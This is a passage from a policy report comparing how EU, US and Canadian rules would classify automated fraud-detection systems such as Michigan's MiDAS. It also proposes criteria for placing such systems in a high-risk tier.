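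Those remedies begin only after the ban, though, and each deals with one person, so they do little to uncover a pattern. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Very large platforms must consider discrimination when they assess systemic risks, but outsiders cannot use the EU's database to check the accusation because it holds no information about who the users are. The provider of a high-risk system would have to examine its training data for such bias before putting the system into use.

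## Michigan's unemployment fraud system under American and Canadian rules

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse unemployed people of fraud, fine them and collect the money, often without any official looking at the case. The White House's lists of risky AI uses apply to federal agencies, while under a Canadian directive officials score each system with a questionnaire. These two schemes, both built differently from the EU's, would have treated MiDAS in quite different ways.

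### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency paid $47 million for MiDAS. The system compared the weekly earnings that claimants declared with the quarterly wages that employers reported. It spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income, so people who had worked for only part of a quarter could seem to have hidden earnings.

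Michigan's system, MiDAS, treated an unexplained mismatch as fraud, which requires intent, whereas Australia's Robodebt treated it only as a debt. MiDAS sent the claimant a short questionnaire, usually through their online account with the agency. It asked whether they had deliberately given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to the money. The agency had programmed the system to find fraud if the claimant chose certain answers or did not reply within about ten days. Many people never saw the questions because they had found work and stopped logging in. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a class action filed in 2015 was challenging determinations made this way.

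State law set the penalty at up to four times the overpayment. If the system judged that a claimant had been overpaid $1,500, the claimant could owe $7,500 before interest, including the repayment, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the state fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

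A major fault in importing data also meant that MiDAS often accused people of fraud based on incomplete files. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records the Detroit Free Press obtained about the fault.

### What the reviews and the courts found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first re-examined about 22,000 cases that the computer's flag had decided without human review, and found no fraud in 93% of them. That is a precision of 7%, half that of the hypothetical welfare score in the example of 100,000 claimants.

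Some of these people had still been overpaid. Michigan Public (2016) interviewed Blanche Jackson, who won her appeal against a fraud finding but, according to the state, still owed $4,000. Honest mistakes like hers explain part of the 93%.

Staff had played some part in most of the remaining cases, and those accusations were more reliable but still often wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was reviewing about 28,000 further cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had checked that year. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the staff helped. Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

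People who managed to appeal usually won. Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency's fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, and that many people had never received notice of the accusation. The queue for a hearing peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The state then fought the class action for seven years. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October. The settlement covered only about 3,000 people because a short deadline for suing the state had shut out most of the others. It came to roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The state separately refunded money it had wrongly collected.

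Michigan's legislators also changed the law so that the agency can find fraud only if an employee examines the facts and independently concludes that the person acted deliberately. A discrepancy found by a computer is not enough. This rule applies to any software, regardless of risk tier.

### The White House lists

The United States has no general AI law that sorts systems into tiers. The closest equivalent is a pair of memoranda on federal agencies' own use of AI, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees those agencies.

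OMB's first memorandum, from March 2024, listed uses that agencies had to presume were "rights-impacting". These included detecting fraudulent use of government services and assigning penalties in connection with benefits. Legislators in the EU and Colorado, by contrast, explicitly excluded fraud detection from a category. The OMB entry also named what the system does to people, which Annex III of the AI Act seldom does.

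An agency with a system on the list had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions, watch for discrimination, tell people about adverse decisions, and give them a way to have a human reconsider. If it could not comply, it had to get a waiver or stop using the system. The research institute Data & Society (2023) supported the presumption in its comments on the draft because it would spare agencies a long risk assessment for systems already known to do harm. An agency's chief AI officer could override the presumption by deciding that a particular system did not meet the definition.

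The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new one has a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It still lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including decisions about federal benefits, and still requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. The new memorandum drops the specific duties to look for unequal effects on particular groups and to notify people of adverse decisions. A December 2025 memorandum covers ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy, not benefit checks.

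The important words for fraud systems are "principal basis". A MiDAS finding was the whole basis for the penalty. A score used only to choose whom to investigate is the principal basis for the investigation but perhaps not for any later penalty, so an agency could argue that its system falls outside the category. The memorandum applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, which weakens that argument but does not rule it out.

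MiDAS would have fallen outside both memoranda anyway. Their definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it would probably have excluded MiDAS, as the EU AI Act's definition excludes Robodebt. More importantly, the memoranda bind federal agencies and not states. Unemployment insurance is a joint scheme that the states run under federal law, and the federal government influences them mainly through funding. In 2016 Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, warned that the state could lose federal funding for administering its "lawless" claims system.

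### Food stamps and the cost of errors

States also run SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program or "food stamps", which helps about 36 million people buy food. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, most states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover part of that cost.

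The charge depends on the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments and mostly reflects honest mistakes. A state will pay 5% of the cost of benefits if its error rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. At that year's rates, 35 states could have to pay, according to a Brookings analysis that Blake cites.

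These steps make small improvements very valuable. For example, a state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year with an error rate of 10.2% owes $150 million. If it cuts the rate to 9.8%, it owes $100 million, so removing $4 million of errors saves it $50 million.

The main error rate does not include families whom a state wrongly turns away, which officials measure separately. So the rate does not rise if a caseworker responds to a flag by asking for another document and the family gives up. Congress added another odd incentive by letting states with particularly high error rates delay the SNAP cost shift by up to two years, which states with better records cannot do, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*.

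Michigan is one of several states that have bought software to find errors before they make payments. The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a Senate subcommittee that this was "a massive improvement". The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot calculate its precision.

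Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that gives each potential error a risk score. SAS reported that the product helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. At that rate it would pay for itself in about eight months, not counting any reduction in the new charge. Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislators have approved $4 million for machine learning. Seven members of Congress from Florida objected that the technology was "relatively unproven".

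Whether these systems are adversarial-facing is debatable. An underpaid family gains if the software spots the mistake, and states say caseworkers still make every decision. But SAS markets the product as a way to find deliberate fraud and abuse as well as human error, and the savings it reports come from overpayments.

Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked the state for evidence that its tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. It also asked whether the state had obtained federal approval, which is a condition of running the programme and not an AI rule. The US Department of Agriculture, which funds SNAP, published principles for states' use of AI in April 2024. USDA (2024) describes them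 as a response to President Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Colorado's law probably excludes fraud prevention, and it doesn't protect people in Michigan.

A state can also cut errors without scoring anyone. Government Executive (2026) describes a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about policy, such as how a change in income affects a benefit, and cites the rules it relies on. A wrong answer may lead the caseworker to make a mistake, but it does not put the family under suspicion.

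### The case for wider data matching

Governments lose a great deal of money to fraud, and better data would prevent some of it. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, argues that Congress should make sure agencies can match data across permanent benefits and the temporary ones created in recessions. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, an emergency Covid-19 benefit, had an improper payment rate of 36%, and Weidinger says even this figure understates taxpayers' losses. In Michigan, the state's crackdown on unemployment fraud had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions by December 2023, and had recovered more than $90 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

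Graham (2026) reports in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts* that Chad Bungard, an official at the Social Security Administration's watchdog, said criminals are turning to AI to commit fraud while the government is turning to it to fight them.

Data matching works best when the records directly show what the agency needs to know. If a claimant is dead, or if forty claims pay into one bank account, something is almost certainly wrong. Quarterly wage records could not show what a claimant earned in a particular week, and no matching could have shown what the claimant intended. Weekly payroll records might have prevented some of MiDAS's errors, because the system would not have had to spread quarterly wages across weeks. But the agency could not reliably import the data it already had.

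Wider matching also produces more cases than staff can handle. Between January 2020 and 8 December 2022, Michigan's agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a free-market think tank. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of those. Many of the unpaid claims may have been fraudulent, given the scale of identity theft at the time. Any honest claimants among them were left without benefits and had received no fraud accusation that they could appeal.

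### A directive that covers fixed rules

In Canada the federal government runs unemployment insurance, so a Canadian MiDAS would come under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive dates from 2019 and is an internal government policy, not an act of parliament. It applies to systems that federal departments have developed, bought or significantly changed since April 2020.

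The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This includes handwritten rules as well as machine learning. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the policy, excludes plain calculations and clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Dividing a quarter's wages by 13 might count as a plain calculation if the law prescribed it. MiDAS would still be covered because it inferred from unanswered questionnaires that people meant to cheat, which replaces human judgment about a person's state of mind.

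The guide's rule on flags is also simpler than the EU's. A system is covered if it contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision, and the guide lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent as an example of a covered use. A Canadian federal department that used a score like Rotterdam's would therefore have to follow the directive.

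The largest gap is that the directive's coverage depends on who runs the system. The Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, is exempt under its own founding law. It also pays the Canada Child Benefit. If it built a model like the Dutch childcare one to look for doubtful claims, the model would not have to be assessed under the directive, but the same model in a social affairs department would.

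### Scoring MiDAS

Before putting a system into use, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A score of up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points for precautions, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

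The points for MiDAS below are estimates. They use the current questions, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and the current maximum for each area. The points for individual answers are taken or inferred from assessments that departments published under an earlier version of the tool. In that version, the mildest of four answers on harm scored one point, so the harshest presumably scores four. The first column shows the answers an optimistic agency might have given before launch, and the second shows answers that reflect what happened.

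| Question on impact | Optimistic agency | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of automation | Full (4) | Full (4) |
| Does it require judgment or discretion? | No (0) | Yes (4) |
| Are the effects reversible? | Reversible (1) | Difficult to reverse (3) |
| How long could they last? | Brief (1) | Years (3) |
| Rights and freedoms | Little or none (1) | High (3) |
| Equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy | Little or none (1) | High (3) |
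| Health and well-being | Little or none (1) | High (3) |
| Economic interests | Little or none (1) | Very high (4) |
| Environment | Little or none (1) | Little or none (1) |
| Being wrongly included or overlooked | Little or none (1) | Very high (4) |
| Remaining impact questions | 3 | 7 |
| **Impact total** | **15** | **39** |

The other five areas are harder to estimate but differ less between the two columns:

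| Area | Maximum | Optimistic agency | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 5 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 15 | 39 |
| Data | 55 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 51 (30%) | 94 (56%) |
| Level | | II | III |

The second total could easily be ten points too high, which would put MiDAS in Level II on either set of answers. Level IV seems out of reach. The worst answer to every impact question gives only 52 points, or 31%, so harm alone cannot put a system above Level II. The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions. In the earlier version, connecting to another IT system was worth four points, presumably as many as causing irreversible harm.

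Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the same pattern in practice. It covers a machine learning model for unemployment insurance. When new information arrives about an old claim, the model predicts whether recalculating the claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit, and the department can close the claims where it predicts no change. The model scored 30 points, 18 of them from questions about data, which put it in Level I. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high and that the system involved no trade-offs between clients and the programme. It acknowledged that the model could miss somebody who was owed more, and it added random manual checks.

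That model is much milder than MiDAS, so a low level may be right. But the answers show that the score depends heavily on who fills in the form. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. Michigan did not know its error rate in 2013, so not knowing would have lowered its score under this rule.

### What each level would have required

The line between Levels II and III matters most for a system like MiDAS. The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows a Level II system to make decisions without direct human involvement, but requires a human to make the final decision at Level III. MiDAS as Michigan ran it would have been allowed at Level II but not at Level III.

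| Duty | Level II | Level III |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision | Software may decide | A human must decide |
| Outside expert review | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that software is involved | The same, plus published documentation of the system |
| Explanation | To the person, when a benefit is refused | The same |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and courses |
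| Approval | No special approval | The department's most senior official |

The deduction for precautions could move a system across this line. If a department ran a better-documented MiDAS and earned 62 of the 77 points for precautions, its score would fall from 94 to 80, or 47%, and the software could again decide alone. Public Services and Procurement Canada has used the deduction to lower a different system's score from 54 to 46, though the system stayed in Level II. Some precautions, such as a way to challenge the decision, would protect a claimant, but others are mostly record-keeping. In the earlier version, letting staff override the system earned two points, the same as keeping an up-to-date log of changes.

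Several duties apply at every level and would have addressed particular failures in Michigan. A department must check that its data are accurate and up to date, which should have exposed the import fault. It must monitor outcomes, which would probably have shown Michigan that it was losing more than nine in ten appeals. It must also consult its lawyers from the start, tell people how to challenge a decision and publish its assessment. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

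Outside review is Canada's main check on departments that understate a system's risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) requires reviewers to first compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the level. However, Level I projects need no review, so a department that scores its project too low can avoid the review that might have corrected the score. Neither the EU AI Act nor the White House memoranda provide for an outsider to check how a welfare fraud score is classified before it is used.

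A human decision at Level III would also have only partly solved the problem. When Michigan's agency rechecked fraud findings from cases in which staff had been involved, it reversed nearly half of them. An official who sees the same averaged wages and unanswered questionnaire may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Whether anyone asks which side the system is on

The Canadian questionnaire covers vulnerability and reversibility more directly than Annex III does. Departments must state whether the programme serves groups that face discrimination, whether the system creates barriers for disabled people, and whether some clients will suffer the worst effects. They must also say how reversible the effects are and how long they could last. The question closest to false positives is about the impact of being "wrongfully included or overlooked", but it combines them with false negatives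 and covers only how serious the mistakes would be, not how common. No scored question covers the base rate or precision.

No question asks whether the system works against the person it assesses, and much of the wording implies that it works for them. Officials must describe the "client needs" that the system will address and how effectively it will meet them, which is a poor fit for software that looks for fraud. They must also describe any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. They could disclose the conflict there, but the answer is free text and appears to carry no points. The only risk question that mentions fraud is about whether criminals might exploit the system.

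Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses the phrase "positive eligibility determinations" in the title of its assessment for a work permit system, listed in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). The phrase means that the software can find an applicant eligible but leaves possible refusals to an officer. The assessment's scoring does not distinguish this design from a system that could only refuse, unless officials reflect the difference in their estimates of harm.

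## Which criteria would have caught these systems

Risk tier schemes would catch some of the systems described so far and miss others. The table applies the rules as they stand in December 2026 and treats Robodebt as if an EU country ran it.

| System | Scheme | Result | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | EU AI Act | Caught | List: point 5(a), on public benefits |
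| Amsterdam's Smart Check | EU AI Act | Very probably caught | List: point 5(a) |
| Rotterdam's welfare score | EU AI Act | Probably caught | List: point 5(a), if it covers choosing whom to investigate |
| Robodebt | EU AI Act | Probably missed | Definition: fixed rules, no inference |
| Dutch student grant profile | EU AI Act | Probably missed | Definition |
| Bank's payslip check | EU AI Act | Missed | Exemption for financial fraud |
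| Health insurer's claims check | EU AI Act | Missed | List: covers only risk assessment and pricing |
| Instagram account ban | EU AI Act | Missed | List: no entry for moderation |
| Instagram account ban, user in the EU | Digital Services Act | Caught | Size: over 45 million users |
| The same ban on a small forum | Digital Services Act | Mostly missed | Size threshold |
| MiDAS | White House memorandum | Missed | Definition, and the memorandum doesn't bind states |
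| MiDAS, run by a federal department | Canadian directive | Caught | Level II or III, depending on the answers |

The filter lets none of them out, because every system here that matches an entry in Annex III does profiling.

In all these cases an operator used software to look for people who had broken a rule or seemed to have. The operator held the records and chose the test, and the people it assessed could often see neither. People whom the software wrongly flagged lost money, time or reputation, while the operator usually lost little. Hardly any operator could say how many innocent people it had flagged.

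The cases differ in what happened after the assessment. Rotterdam sent an investigator, while Michigan imposed a fine. Dutch parents could not turn to another benefits office, but a refused borrower can try another bank. Some of the software learned from past cases, and some followed rules that officials had written. Public bodies ran most of it and companies ran the rest. A law that covered only public operators, or only machine learning, would therefore miss some people who suffered serious harm.

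### Six criteria and three controls

A criterion that catches every system doesn't help sort them by risk, so the test below includes three controls that few people would call high-risk: a spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder, a bank system that holds a card payment until the customer answers one text message, and an antivirus program that locks away suspicious files.

"Partly" means the answer depends on how the provider words the purpose or on what the operator does. The last column contains both real figures and worked examples, and the worked examples are labeled.

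| System | Looks for wrongdoing | Can only hurt the person | Penalty comes first | Person can't leave | Hard to undo | Innocent people flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch childcare model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Robodebt | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown, among 433,000 people with unlawful demands |
| Rotterdam's score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | At most about 1,000 a year |
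| Smart Check | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | About 200 in the pilot, if half the flags were wrong |
| Payslip check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 100 per 10,000 applicants (example) |
| Insurance claims check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Account ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 6,350, if 1% of Meta's removals were wrong |
| MiDAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40,000 in under two years |
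| *Spam filter* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 500,000 messages a day (example) |
| *Held card payment* | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 1,000 per million payments (example) |
| *Antivirus program* | No | No | Yes | No | No | Files, not people |

### Naming what the system looks for

The simplest reform would be to add an entry to Annex III for software that looks for fraud or rule-breaking in any sector. Point 3(d), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, already covers systems for detecting "prohibited behaviour of students during tests". A general version would cover the payslip check, the claims check and the account ban.

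The weakness of a criterion based on purpose is that the provider describes the purpose. The Dutch childcare model looked for incorrect applications, Smart Check looked for applications that needed investigating, and the British government describes its reviews of Universal Credit claims as checks on accuracy. An entry that used the word "fraud" would give vendors a reason to leave that word out of their descriptions.

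Adding "errors" to the entry would solve that but also cover a lot of clerical software. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes a program that flags incomplete forms so that an office can return them to the applicant, and says that it could pass the filter as a narrow procedural task. The Dutch benefits office found similar gaps, such as missing signatures, and reclaimed whole years of support. A description of what each program detects would hardly distinguish the two.

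The function also catches the spam filter and the held card payment. It finds nearly all the right systems, but cannot rank them.

### Outputs that can only make things worse

This criterion is whether any result of the system could leave the person it assesses better off. Holding a card payment can, because it may stop a thief from emptying the customer's account. Antivirus software also protects the person whose files it checks. A fraud flag on a benefit claim has no such upside for the claimant.

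Whether a system meets this criterion depends on what it is compared with. If an office pays low-scoring applicants faster than before, its vendor can say that the score helps most people. The British reviews also look for claimants who are getting too little, so a model that selected cases for them would not meet the criterion, even though some reviews end in large debts. A vendor could avoid the criterion by adding a feature that finds the occasional underpayment and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

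Credit scores also fail the criterion, since lenders use them to grant loans as well as refuse them, and nobody proposes taking them off the high-risk list. The criterion could therefore add systems to the list but not replace the existing entries.

### Penalties that come before a hearing

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Instagram bans all made people disprove an accusation after the penalty or demand for money had arrived. This is probably the worst feature they share. But a criterion based on it would miss Rotterdam, where an investigator was involved before any benefit was cut, and would catch all three controls. For example, a spam filter gives the sender no chance to respond before it acts, and the bank asks the customer by text to rebut a suspicion.

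This criterion also describes the operator's procedure more than the software. Two welfare offices can buy the same scoring system, and one can stop payments when someone is flagged while the other waits for a finding. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies the system before either office has used it. But the conditions of use are part of the intended purpose, so the provider could state in the instructions that nobody may suspend payments based on a flag alone. If the criterion led vendors to do that, and buyers complied, it would achieve much of its purpose.

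### No way out, and no way back

The criterion of whether a person can leave works well for the controls, because a customer can use another card or uninstall an antivirus program, and someone whose email lands in the junk folder can telephone. The welfare claimants had no alternative.

Whether people can leave is a less useful criterion for private systems. A refused borrower can go elsewhere until the bank files a fraud marker that other lenders can see. A patient who has paid for private health insurance for ten years can leave, but a new insurer may charge much more for someone who now needs treatment. Used alone, the criterion would also cover every government program, including one that sorts incoming post, because nobody can leave the state.

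How hard the harm is to undo separates the controls from the worst cases just as well, but it is difficult to judge in advance because it depends heavily on how the operator handles complaints. Meta restored some accounts within hours of a journalist's call, while other users waited months. The loss also depends on the person's circumstances, such as whether a held payment was for a birthday present or a house.

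### Counting innocent people

If *N* people go through a system, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the share of honest people whom it wrongly flags, the expected number of innocent people flagged is

*N*(1 − *b*)*f*.

This gives the 9,800 honest claimants in the earlier welfare example. The count is the only criterion that shows the provider the size of the problem, but it ranks systems in almost the reverse of the right order. A spam filter that handles 500 million genuine messages a day and misfiles one in a thousand makes 500,000 mistakes daily, while Smart Check's pilot may have made about 200 in total. Any threshold high enough to exclude the spam filter would also exclude every welfare system.

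The count also depends on which event the provider chooses to count. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the chance of harm may be tiny for one interaction with a system and large for a year of interactions with a whole population. For the same system, a bank could truthfully report a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest applicant's payslip, or a near-certainty of wrongly rejecting at least one this week. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but does not specify which event the probability refers to.

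Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators look at how bad the harm would be and consider probability only for systems above some level of severity. Under this approach, the spam filter drops out before anyone counts its errors. The error count is more useful for deciding how much testing and human checking a system that could do serious harm needs.

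### A combined criterion and what else it catches

A high-risk tier defined by two of the criteria together would have covered all eight systems in the second table and none of the controls. The first criterion is that the system looks for errors or rule-breaking by a person. The second is that its operator can respond by refusing, stopping, reclaiming or closing something that the person cannot replace or recover within a few days. Rotterdam's score meets the second criterion because an investigation could end in the loss of a person's income.

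The EU and American rules would still not cover Robodebt and MiDAS, because neither system is likely to count as AI. No criterion for sorting AI systems can fix that. Legislators would have to widen the definition of covered systems, as Canada did, or impose the duty outside AI law.

The combined criterion would also cover systems this report has barely mentioned, such as checks on car insurance claims, software that looks for forged references in rental applications, plagiarism detectors, systems that marketplaces use to expel sellers, and the money laundering checks that lead banks to close accounts. Some of these seem to belong in the tier. Including others would raise costs for thousands of firms, some of which run the checks because another law requires them to. The number of systems this would add is hard to estimate, and a legislator would want to know it before adopting the criterion.

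### What Article 7(2) already contains

The EU AI Act already has most of the ingredients. Article 7(2) lists eleven matters that the European Commission must consider before it changes Annex III. They include

- an imbalance of power between the person and the deployer, or the person's vulnerability,
- how far people depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out of it,
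- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome,
- and whether existing EU law offers effective redress.

The article also specifies that an outcome with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Other items cover the system's benefits and any past harm shown by reports or documented complaints. No item covers who has to prove what or how rare the wrongdoing is.

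These criteria determine which uses are listed in Annex III, and providers don't apply them when classifying a product. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the match between a system's intended purpose and a listed use the "only relevant determinant" under Annex III. Even the filter involves no separate assessment of harm. So the provider of an unlisted system never has to consider how much people depend on the result.

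The Commission can amend the list by delegated act, a shortened procedure that lets it change parts of a law unless the Parliament or the member states object. The legal scholar Cabral explains in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed.

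The claims check seems the easiest to add. Private health insurance is already in the essential services area, and refusing to pay for an operation can do as much harm as refusing to insure someone.

The payslip check is in the same area, and the risk looks equal, because a forgery verdict can stop someone from getting a mortgage just as a low credit score can. But the legislators wrote the fraud exemption into the entry themselves. A delegated act may change only the non-essential parts of a law, so a bank could argue in court that the exemption was a political choice that the Commission cannot reverse.

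Account bans are even harder to fit under the criteria, because none of the eight areas is about online platforms. The draft guidelines reserve the term "essential private service" for services whose loss would affect people about as much as losing housing, electricity or telecommunications. Social media is not among their examples, though a shopkeeper who finds customers on Instagram might call it essential.

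Cabral regards the limit to eight areas as the procedure's main defect, because a plainly dangerous use in a new area would have to wait for ordinary legislation. Even a narrow change to another EU law, on cybersecurity certificates, took more than a year and a half. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to extend the areas or add new ones.

### Proposals for changing the classification

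Cabral would replace the closed list with a test that every provider carries out, perhaps based on the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act already requires of some deployers. Systems now on the list would be presumed high-risk, and a provider could rebut that presumption only by meeting the filter's conditions. Providers would then have to assess the payslip check and the account ban in some way. Whether these systems were classified as high-risk would depend on the questions and on how honestly providers answered them.

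Claudio Novelli and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, also propose judging concrete scenarios rather than fields of application, based on how the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the response to the risk interact. This would suit systems that look for wrongdoing, because a score that leads to a phone call and a score that stops a payment would be different scenarios.

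Human Rights Watch proposed a more radical measure in *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* (2021), its critique of the first draft of the Act. It called for a ban on scoring that predicts benefit fraud from records of people's past behaviour. The ban would have stopped Rotterdam's model and probably France's, but not Robodebt's averaging formula, which predicted nothing about behaviour. Legislators extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies but left ordinary fraud scores legal.

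In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Oxford law professor Sandra Wachter criticises the final text for its reliance on self-certification, its weak oversight and its far-reaching exceptions for the public and private sectors, which she blames on lobbying by large technology companies and member states. Exceptions are only part of the problem here, because only one of the eight systems in the second table, the payslip check, escapes through one. Replacing self-certification with outside assessment would help with the listed systems, but a product would still go unassessed if its provider decided it wasn't on the list.

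In June and July 2025, before it wrote the draft guidelines, the Commission held a consultation that included questions about what to add to Annex III. The digital rights group Access Now argues in its reply, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), that the hand-held face and fingerprint scanners Greek police use during stops should count as high-risk even though they do not work at a distance. It refers to them as systems "used against individuals", which comes close to making the relationship between operator and person the criterion, though only for biometrics.

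The draft published in 2026 keeps to the technical distinction. For example, it places a scanner outside the high-risk entry when an officer uses it to check someone's fingerprint against the print stored on that person's own identity card. Access Now was concerned about coercion, which may be just as strong when the officer is standing in front of the person.

The Commission has also published a method for rating risks to rights, meant for EU-funded AI researchers (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights, so a very serious effect on someone's livelihood would stay visible beside a trivial effect on their privacy. This avoids a fault in Canada's questionnaire, in which a department's good answers about data can offset severe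 harm to people. However, the method does not change which tier a system falls into.

### Fraud has victims too

Anyone who wants to put fraud checks in a higher tier has to account for the frauds that slower or more cautious checks would let through. Those frauds take pensions from individuals as well as money from banks and treasuries. Fraud and fraud checks can also harm the same person. When a criminal claims benefits in a stolen name, the system flags the victim's name.

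The objection would be decisive if operators already weighed both kinds of mistake. They mostly weigh the one that costs them money. Suppose a bank loses £100,000 on a fraudulent mortgage and earns £5,000 on an honest one. If *p* is the chance that an application is fraudulent, refusing it pays when

*p* × 100,000 > (1 − *p*) × 5,000,

which is whenever *p* is above about 4.8%. Among applicants just over that line, 95 in 100 are honest, and the bank is still right to refuse them as far as its own accounts go. If each honest applicant also loses £20,000 because the purchase falls through, and the bank had to count that loss, the line would move to 20%.

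A high-risk tier wouldn't force the bank to use the higher cutoff. It would require the provider to measure how many honest applicants fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, and any argument about the right cutoff has to start with that measurement. Some fraud would get through as a result, and a legislator should admit that.

### Would cheats learn the rules?

Operators often resist scrutiny by arguing that people who know how a system works will get around it. The Dutch government made this argument when it kept SyRI's risk model secret. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016), which began a body of theory on the question, models it as a game. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then changes their features if they would gain more from being accepted than they would lose by changing. An institution that expects this can choose a rule that accounts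 for these changes.

Suppose a bank's program scores payslips on how genuine they look and accepts those above 50. Improving a forgery by more than 10 points is not worth it to the forger. Once forgers learn the rule, everyone with a forgery that scores between 40 and 50 will improve it enough to pass. The bank can respond by raising the cutoff to 60, which rejects these forgeries again. But honest applicants whose payslips score between 50 and 60, perhaps because a small employer uses unusual software, must now provide extra proof or go without the loan.

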